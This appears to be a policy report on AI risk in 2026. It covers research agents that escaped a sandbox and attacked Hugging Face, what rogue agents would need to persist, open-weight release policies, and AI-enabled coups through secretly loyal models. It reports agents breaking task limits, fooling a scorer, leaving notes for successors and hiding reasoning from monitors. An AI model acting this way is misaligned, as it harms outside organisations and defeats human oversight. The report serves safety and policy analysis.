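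According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal (November 2026), there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The essay argues that they had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured sandbox. It also argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, but OpenAI had turned off its cyber filters for the test, so it isn't a counterexample.

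The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, since people apply it both to a model that follows a harmful instruction and to one that ignores a harmless instruction. People do use the word loosely, but that matters less here because the agents broke an explicit limit on their task and often wrote that they were doing so.

California shares some of the essay's scepticism. Its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack foreseeable, given what OpenAI knew about its models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate, not a measurement.

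The sceptics are right about the set-up, but their point about volition doesn't settle whether an AI can be an actor. People also learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, according to the essay itself, and nobody concludes that they had no part in it. If OpenAI knew its models might attack outsiders, that is a reason both to hold it responsible and to take the models' tendencies seriously. The agents qualify as actors under the narrow definition used here. It is harder to say whether better testing will end such incidents, and the two sides should expect different outcomes.

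| What to watch | If the main problem is poor set-up | If this is an early warning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents after developers repair their tests | They become rare and stay rare | They continue, because stronger models find new gaps | One escape on September 20, which OpenAI detected within minutes |
| Newer models in the same test | They break limits no more often than older ones | They try more often | Astra completed more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which skill alone might explain |
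| Concealment | Agents use only the tricks that training rewarded | Agents increasingly deceive the people who oversee them | In July agents tried to fool the scorer and rarely tried to fool people |
| Commercial agents with safeguards on | They stay within their tasks | Some attack outsiders without being asked | No clear case, according to the Breakthrough Journal essay |

The last row would be the most persuasive. A single well-documented attack by an ordinary customer's agent, with every safeguard working, would weaken the sceptical view more than another escape from a laboratory would. Several years without such an attack, while models became much more capable, would be strong evidence for the sceptical view.

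Better investigations could help sooner. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer either question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both.

People on both sides can support many of the same measures. Whether the AI is a careless tool or an early threat, it makes sense to isolate test machines, monitor agents, report incidents promptly, make developers pay for damage and teach models to stop. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and asking for help. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The California complaint alleges that the September 20 run continued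 for two hours after OpenAI's system had detected the escape, so staff may find this rule hard to follow.

OpenAI and the Breakthrough Journal essay are likely to disagree about slowing AI development. OpenAI accepts that it may have to pace new capabilities so that its safeguards can keep up. The essay raises the concern that fear of machines acting on their own distracts from the more obvious danger of people misusing them.

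### What an agent would need to last

An agent can do serious harm in a short time. The attack inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and an attack of that length on a hospital's systems could kill patients. To do lasting harm against its developer's wishes, an AI would need computers to run on, money or stolen resources to keep them running, some human help, and enough time before anyone stopped it. RAND's requirement that an AI survive without any human maintainers is stricter and would be met later.

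All the agents in the July attack ran on OpenAI's computers. Early on July 12 many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. The attack soon faded. To survive such a shutdown, a model would have to copy its weights to machines that its developer didn't control, and OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to do so.

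Running a copy would also be expensive, but not prohibitively so. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights, so 16 chips is a realistic minimum. The estimates for OpenAI's investigation imply a price of about $1.33 to $5 per chip-hour, so 16 chips would cost between $15,000 and $58,000 a month, and hundreds of copies would cost millions.

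An agent could earn that money, steal it or avoid paying. The criminal who used a coding agent against 17 organisations in 2025 demanded up to $500,000, and one payment of that size would cover the cost of running one copy for more than eight months. But a person directed those attacks, and the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack include no theft of money. The July agents did obtain credentials for cloud services, which could let an agent use somebody else's computers until the owner noticed the bill.

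Human help may be easier for an agent to get than it sounds, because the staff of a rented data centre supply electricity, cooling and repairs without knowing what their customers are running. The agent would still have to open an account, and might have to deceive someone to do it. In an early experiment, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired. In the July attack, one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. This is a single exchange, but it shows that agents willing to break into a company's servers didn't use every means available.

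The July agents had plenty of time to act. The first unauthorised message at OpenAI dates from May 12, 68 days before the company's security alert on July 19. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, with the help of AI that sorts through security warnings. By September, OpenAI was detecting an escape within minutes.

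That improvement relies partly on reading what models write while they reason. Business Standard cites an Axios report in which unnamed sources say some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If the sources are right, the next group of agents might be harder to catch than the July agents, who discussed their plans openly.

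Later agents could also continue a project after the agents that started it had stopped running. Some agents left detailed notes for others assigned the same exercise before their own time ran out. OpenAI erased the first message board in early July while repairing an outage, but new agents had built another by July 8. After July 13, a later group found that board and adopted the methods earlier agents had left there. A developer that shuts down a group of agents therefore also has to find and remove what they left behind.

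## Downloadable models and DeepSeek's release policy

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, including people who would fail an identity check. The company can't see what they ask the model to do, and it can't stop the model.

The developer's filters don't come with the download, because they are mostly separate programs on its own servers. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusals it learned in training, which others can remove cheaply. The developer also can't recall a popular model, because a single surviving copy would be enough to put it back into circulation. According to Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026), people had downloaded the Chinese company DeepSeek's models more than 75 million times from Hugging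 Face by February 2026. One company can download the same model many times, so this isn't a count of users.

### Who can run the largest models

Anyone can download a very large model, but few people can run one at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model takes additional memory, so a realistic minimum is 24 chips (three servers of eight).

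Buying those chips would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but renting all 24 would cost between $32 and $120 an hour, based on the $1.33 to $5 per chip-hour implied by the estimates for OpenAI's investigation. A criminal who needed the model for a ten-hour attack would pay $320 to $1,200. He would still have to know how to set up the model, and the rental company might ask who he was.

He could also pay a hosting company that runs open-weight models for its customers. Such a company can add its own filters, but he can look for one that doesn't. Smaller models can run at home. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming graphics card. Hardware costs keep the largest models out of most people's homes, but they hardly affect a state, a company or an organised criminal group.

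### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The European Union's Code of Practice lists nearly the same four risks, but adds nuclear and radiological weapons.

DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each of these areas, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre overall could therefore face the strictest rules if it is unusually good at hacking. The table follows IT之家's description of the levels in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

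| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model online and publish its weights |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, and explicit approval; before publishing weights, also a test without safeguards and consideration of a release in stages |
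| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis; no publication of weights unless DeepSeek shows and records a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, the company estimates the risk remaining after its protective measures and measures how far it falls below that level, which is the safety margin. Suppose the red line were a 1 in 100 chance per year that a model enables a severe attack, and DeepSeek estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000. This tenfold margin would be reassuring if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, but not if it could be wrong by a factor of twenty. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

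DeepSeek approves online service and downloads separately, so permission to offer a model through its website or API does not cover publishing the weights (Exame, 2026). This makes sense because DeepSeek can monitor requests and repair its filters only while a model runs on its own servers. For the same reason, it tests candidates for download with those filters switched off, which is closer to how outside users will run them. A thorough test would also include trying to train away the model's refusals, since those users can do that too.

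### A standard that moves with other companies' models

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds mainly by what a model can help someone do, whereas DeepSeek's levels depend on which other models exist. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70 on a hacking test, the best model of any kind scores 90, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 75. The new model is at L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 80, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the extra analysis, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed.

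The reasoning behind L1 is that a model adds little risk if people can already download a better one. That is often true, but not if the better one needs 24 chips and the new one runs on a laptop, because many more people could use the new one privately.

The threshold for L3, the strictest level, also rises as frontier models improve. OpenAI's Astra has raised the frontier since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so a model as skilled as Mythos Preview might count only as L2 in December. DeepSeek would still have to carry out a red-line analysis, but the explicit ban on publishing weights without a sufficient margin applies at L3.

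DeepSeek makes every important judgement itself. It chooses the models for comparison, draws the red lines and decides how much margin is sufficient. Its own ethics committee approves L2 releases, and the evidence for an L3 release goes into an internal record. The company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. That is hard to avoid in a young field, but outsiders can't see these judgements to check them. The industry's record on disclosure is also poor. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%).

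The policy doesn't withhold the weights of any particular model, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Nobody will know how strict the policy is until DeepSeek wants to publish a model that reaches L2 or L3.

### Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba

DeepSeek's Chinese rivals had already begun to limit what people could download. In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, failing twice as often as a similar version trained without the restrictions, which scored 90.5%.

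Nobody has independently verified these results, and the restricted model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could meet that aim while making each model more dangerous than its last, as long as some other model is more dangerous.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released on November 4. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent trained the model to find and help fix software flaws, but left out training material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

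Removing a skill from a model's weights is more durable than adding a filter, which anyone who downloads the model can switch off. But someone with enough expertise and computing power can train the model on the missing material to restore the skill. Removal also takes away some skills that defenders need. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not a perfect one.

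Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max. It still releases the weights of smaller models, including one with 35 billion parameters that TechNode lists in its news from early December. Alibaba may have had a commercial motive as well as safety, because customers who can't download its best model have to pay to use it on a server.

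Government pressure probably contributed. On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or ban, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft, which isn't yet in force, would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could limit foreign use of "world-leading" models. Chinese leaders still promote openness, however. The Wire China reports that in July President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source, though he warned about AI in the same speech.

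### The case for openness in 2024

The most influential argument against restricting open weights is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in early 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics often described a danger without comparing it with the danger from search engines, older software or closed models. They found too little research to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. The clearest exception was fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had already made easier to produce. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

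The American government reached a similar position that summer. President Biden had requested a study of open weights in a 2023 order, and the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

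Both conclusions were reasonable at the time. The best downloadable models of early 2024 could explain an attack or write a short program, but they could not take over a company network by themselves.

### Whether the argument still holds

The comparison Kapoor and his colleagues proposed is still the right one, but its result for cyberattacks has changed. Closed models can now find and exploit flaws that no older tool had found, and downloadable models are months behind them. If someone published an unfiltered model as skilled as Mythos Preview, attackers would gain far more than they did from any open model of 2024.

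Better protection of closed models also increases the marginal risk of open ones. In early 2024, people could often trick a closed chatbot into answering, so a criminal gained little by downloading an open model instead. Astra refuses most such attempts, and OpenAI can close the account of anyone who keeps trying, so an equally skilled open model without filters would now be much more useful to a criminal.

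Attackers use open-weight models. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This isn't evidence of marginal risk, because nobody knows what the same hackers would have achieved with another tool.

The older conclusion about biological weapons holds up better for novices, since most of them still can't do the laboratory work. It is less reassuring about experts, who would no longer have to justify their questions to anyone.

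Another problem with the American advice to monitor before acting is that a government waiting for evidence of harm from a downloadable model will get it too late to withdraw the model. Monitoring can still work if officials test the best closed models and treat the results as a forecast of what people will soon be able to download. The American testing scheme of August 2026 could provide such a forecast, although it excludes open-weight models.

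### How long the delay is

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Its 2025 tests found a longer gap, though not necessarily on the same tasks. Epoch AI puts the gap in overall capabilities at about 4 months.

The length of the tasks that models can complete gives some idea of how big a difference in ability these months represent. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as those an open model 4 months behind can complete, and about 2.8 times as long if the gap is 7 months. If progress speeds up, the same number of months represents a bigger difference.

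Open models that trail closed ones on average may still be strong in one field. Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking of models for programming web pages, according to The Wire China. Open models may not always trail in the most dangerous skill either.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

The gap gives defenders time to prepare, provided they can use the closed model first. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so if the gap is 4 to 7 months, a downloadable model with similar cyber skills would appear between August and November. Ideally, by then software makers would have used Mythos Preview to find the flaws that the later model could exploit, and users would have installed the patches.

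Suppose the maker of a hospital's records system takes one month to get access to the closed model and use it to scan the system, and two more months to write and test a patch. The hospital then needs two months to check that the patch doesn't break anything and to install it, so the whole job takes five months. If the open model arrives after seven months, the hospital has two months to spare, but if it arrives after four, the hospital is exposed for a month. If the maker has to wait two months longer for access, the job takes seven months, and the hospital has no time to spare even when the open model arrives after seven.

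Browser makers can do much better because they can send most users an update within days. A water company whose control equipment is too old to patch might need two years to replace it, so it has to use the time differently, for example by disconnecting the equipment from the internet. The argument is weakest for biology. Even the first COVID-19 vaccine, which was exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in the United States.

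Each better closed model will probably find flaws that the previous one missed, and an open model with similar abilities will again follow some months later. If defenders need five months to fix each round of flaws and developers release a significantly better model every three months, defenders will fall further behind.

Developers of open models can lengthen the delay. According to Ding and Anderson, the Chinese company Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it opened its GLM-5.3 model in August. These steps burden a developer much less than keeping a model closed permanently. They also help organisations that had no access to Mythos Preview, although those organisations still have to fix the flaws in time.

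### Who benefits and who would pay

Open weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found it much safer than earlier versions, but it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following the restrictions on it. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, and Fangcun works in AI safety, so both have reasons to praise such testing. But researchers who can only send questions to a closed model learn less about how it works.

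Openness also promotes competition and makes users less dependent on a few companies. When Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer in June 2026, a business that ran a downloaded model could have kept working. A hospital can run a downloaded model in its own building, so patients' records never go to an AI company.

That protection isn't automatic. In October, the Canadian developer Cohere reported that an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba had tried to send a short test message to a server in Beijing during a security test, but the test environment blocked it. Other researchers thought this was probably a habit from training rather than spying, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, and some objected that Cohere had steered the model in its follow-up test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but anyone who doubts its result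 can download the model and repeat the test.

Moonshot argues that open models help defence by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. The argument is a good one where an organisation can't get vetted access to a closed model and has staff who can act on what the open one finds.

If developers stopped publishing their strongest models, it would hurt those organisations, universities, firms that can't send their data elsewhere, and countries without a leading AI company. Developers of closed models would gain customers. Some supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both support them, and Nvidia sells chips that run open models, while Meta has published models of its own. Too much openness would harm the victims of attacks, most of whom have never chosen an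 AI model.

Restricting only the most dangerous skills would harm legitimate users much less than withholding a model's weights. University researchers who study language would hardly notice if Kimi K3.1 Pro were worse at writing exploits, but they would lose a lot if Moonshot published no weights. Security researchers who need that skill could apply for vetted access to a closed model, though some would not get it.

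A single company can't achieve much by withholding its best model. If DeepSeek did so, both its customers and criminals could download one from Moonshot instead. China's draft export rules might bind all Chinese developers at once, but they wouldn't bind American developers, whose open models the US government is promoting.

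## Leaders and insiders who control the models

When a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, its executives and senior staff can still use the model, and so can any government agency it supplies. Filters and identity checks hardly restrain these people, because they decide what the filters block and who passes the checks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the worst thing such people could do, which is seize control of a country. They think the biggest risks come from leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, even in established democracies.

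### Why a coup needs so many people

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or not at all. Lawmakers got into the building, 190 of them voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. He commanded the army, but he couldn't get enough people to act against the parliament.

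Even dictators depend on other people's cooperation, as Davidson and colleagues point out. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, strike or warn the press. A coup plotter doesn't need everyone, and some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. But a battalion has several hundred soldiers, so he still has to win over many people without anyone giving him away. If AI systems did these people's work, he wouldn't need their consent.

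Davidson and colleagues illustrate how large an AI workforce could be with an estimate that the biggest AI company will be able to perform about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If AI could match a person's work with the same amount of computation as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. That range is too wide to be a forecast, and AI may need far more computation than a brain. AI soldiers would also need robot bodies. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but they accept that robots would first have to improve greatly.

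### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. In some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. A better rule is hard to write, because a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may know too little to judge. It may also be easier to deceive than a human soldier, who can talk to his family and read the news.

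A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but secretly works for one person. It would work out for itself when and how to help that person, whereas a simple backdoor makes a model do one fixed thing when it receives a certain signal. An executive could order the AI systems that do a company's research to build this loyalty into its next model. That model would help build it into later ones, until a government or an army bought one. This would be difficult while human engineers still check the work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models with a limited version of such a loyalty, which could escape audits that only examined the models' answers.

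The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. They might use it to take over military robots that the state had already deployed. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties easier to install, because auditors with weaker AI might not find them.

| Risk factor | What the AI would have to do | How close 2026 systems are |
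|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | Replace soldiers, police and officials | Far: agents can do long software tasks, but no army has robots that can replace its infantry |
| Hidden loyalty | Serve one person's interests in changing circumstances and still pass tests | Far: the known examples are narrow and made for research |
| Exclusive access | Outperform both the best human experts and everyone else's AI | Closest in hacking, where a few approved users have stronger tools than the public, but rivals follow within months |

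In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three depended on AI much more advanced than what existed then. Progress since then has been fastest in hacking and AI research. But people still supervise the research that AI does at Anthropic, so an executive who wanted to tamper with the next model would have to get past their own staff.

### Championship debaters against chatbots

A leader who can't replace people has to win them over, so persuasion is the capability closest to political power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers were from Britain's AI Security Institute.

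In the main experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had good reasons to try hard. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

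| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

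The more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Participants were bad at noticing when a persuader made things up. A campaign that didn't care about the truth might therefore lose little by letting its chatbot invent facts.

In another experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

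In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When participants from the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

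### Votes and loyalty are harder to win

These results don't translate directly into votes. The participants discussed policies rather than candidates, and they were volunteers paid to sit through a long conversation that most voters would quit. Suppose a campaign in a country with 10 million voters gets 500,000 of them to talk to its chatbot, and 2% of those switch from the rival candidate. The margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election, and the rival can use a chatbot too.

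The effects fade quickly, but they could still influence a vote if a campaign held its conversations the day before. A campaign could also talk to the same people every week, and nobody has tested whether the effects would then last or add up.

The donation experiment shows only that AI can change what people do when very little is at stake. The canvassers' firm had raised an average of about £36.50 from each real donor, whereas a soldier who joins a coup risks prison or death. Participants weren't asked to break a law or betray a colleague. They also talked to strangers by text, while officers often know one another and can meet in person. The study is weak evidence about whether AI could win over the people a coup needs.

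Even if every campaign had the same AI model, the company that developed it could favour one side by choosing which positions the model would argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. A government could put pressure on the company over that choice. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that any American administration could use its loosely defined powers over AI to punish a company whose models it considers "too woke".

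### Whether persuasion deserves a threshold

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to test for before release. The company dropped it from the list in April 2025 and said it would rely on its terms of use, which restrict political campaigning, and on monitoring for misuse. But Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

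Persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria poorly, because they require a risk to be measurable and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Opinions change one conversation at a time, opponents can reply, and the follow-up suggests that most of the effect wears off. But an election result stands even if voters change their minds a month later. Monitoring customers also does nothing about a company's own leaders, who can use its models without being customers.

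The Hackenburg study weakens the objection that persuasion is too hard to measure, but it also shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. If the threshold were the ability to persuade people better than expert humans can in a text conversation, current models would already have passed it without any obvious political upheaval. The danger depends more on how many people a model talks to, how often, and whether its claims are true. Google's threshold is based on how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, which is closer to the real concern, but it gives no figures. A threshold like this would be more useful for limiting mass campaigns than for deciding whether to release a model.

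### Use behind closed doors

Most rules for frontier AI apply when a company releases a model, but the company's staff use it before then. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, each major model spends months inside the company, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see what dangers it poses. Companies never release some models, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

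Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of internal use a "critical blind spot" and recommended that companies test models for scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims, before employees use them. Amos Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (October 2026), written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argued that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Covering internal use matters even more for an executive with bad intentions than for a badly behaved model, since the executive could do everything he needed to without releasing anything.

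California's SB 53 covers internal use, but it defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage. It would probably not cover an executive who used a model loyal to them to gain political power without causing such harm.

Governments also use AI in secret. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (Guariglia, 2026), made on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes using generative AI for mass surveillance, partly because of government secrecy. If an agency's model wrongly marks people as threats, those people and the lawmakers who are supposed to supervise the agency may never find out.

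### Fewer terrorists with access, more power for the rest

The measures that keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and criminals also leave fewer people with access to it. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that if regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, "the few with access would acquire great power". In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a series of hurried decisions moving control of AI towards the state and its intelligence agencies, even though the decisions are often partly reversed. He doesn't think officials or companies are deliberately grabbing power.

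How widely a model should be shared depends on how bad a seizure of power would be. Suppose that opening a model to everyone would lead to one major terrorist attack a year, and that restricting it would prevent nearly all of these attacks but raise the yearly chance of a successful coup from 0.1% to 0.5%. Restriction is then the better choice unless a coup would do more than 250 times as much harm as an attack. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. Davidson and colleagues fear that a ruler with loyal AI could stay in power indefinitely, and anyone who agrees might put the harm of a coup well above that of 250 attacks.

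A government could deny criminals access to a model without restricting it to a handful of people. It could make sure that courts, legislators, rival companies and independent researchers have access. Vetted access could work this way, but so far it has mainly gone to companies and organisations that can repair software.

### Rivals, institutions and the lack of a precedent

Competition is one reason to doubt that a small group could get far enough ahead. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and several American companies are closer to it. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher if only one developer leads, but they still consider it serious if several do.

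A short lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its rival and starts progressing five times as fast, while the rival continues at the normal rate. Six months later, the leader is ahead by 28 months of normal progress. The rival would probably speed up too, so this is close to a worst case. Foreign competition is also poor protection against a domestic coup, because a Chinese company with an equally good model would not stop an American president from using AI against Americans.

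Institutions are a better defence. Courts have ruled both for and against the government in its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, so the government's power over the company is open to challenge. Judges, officials and officers can resist as long as their institutions depend on them. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe would come later, if AI replaced so many of the staff who carry out orders that a leader could ignore the rest. Armies and ministries would need years to replace that many people, so legislators have time to set limits.

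Nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind. The necessary AI doesn't exist, so the lack of attempts is little evidence about the future. With no attempts to study, the argument rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would want to seize power, and without that number nobody can calculate the risk.

### Who could check the people in charge

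**Outside evaluators.** Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to test whether models obey published rules, including rules against helping with a coup. Evaluators who worked inside a company could also examine models it never releases. But the company could limit what they examined and published, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. So evaluators would need a legal right to see internal models and to report to someone the company can't dismiss.

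**Checks for hidden loyalties.** Auditors who can only question a model may miss even a narrow loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that auditors also examine the model itself, its training data and its training code. The data may be especially revealing, because making a model secretly loyal might require unusual training. Companies have good reason to protect this material from theft, but an executive with something to hide could cite the same risk to refuse auditors access. Security measures would also have to work against senior executives, who usually have the authority to override them.

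**Shared control.** Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. But if the suppliers all built on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all their systems. Sharing access with more institutions also gives thieves and spies more targets.

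Congress could require the executive to get its approval before deploying a major AI system. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress can't regulate everything in advance because such systems involve too many separate choices. Approval would be a weak check if the president's party controlled Congress and voted for whatever he wanted.

A new regulator could take on some of this work. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create an expert agency that enforces safety testing and transparency. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, objects in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would itself concentrate too much power. An agency that could inspect companies but not block their models would concentrate less power,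 though it would also be less able to stop anyone.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They hope that some, such as limits a supplier builds into its product, would survive, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try to seize power. But a government can get around one supplier's limits by turning to another, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.
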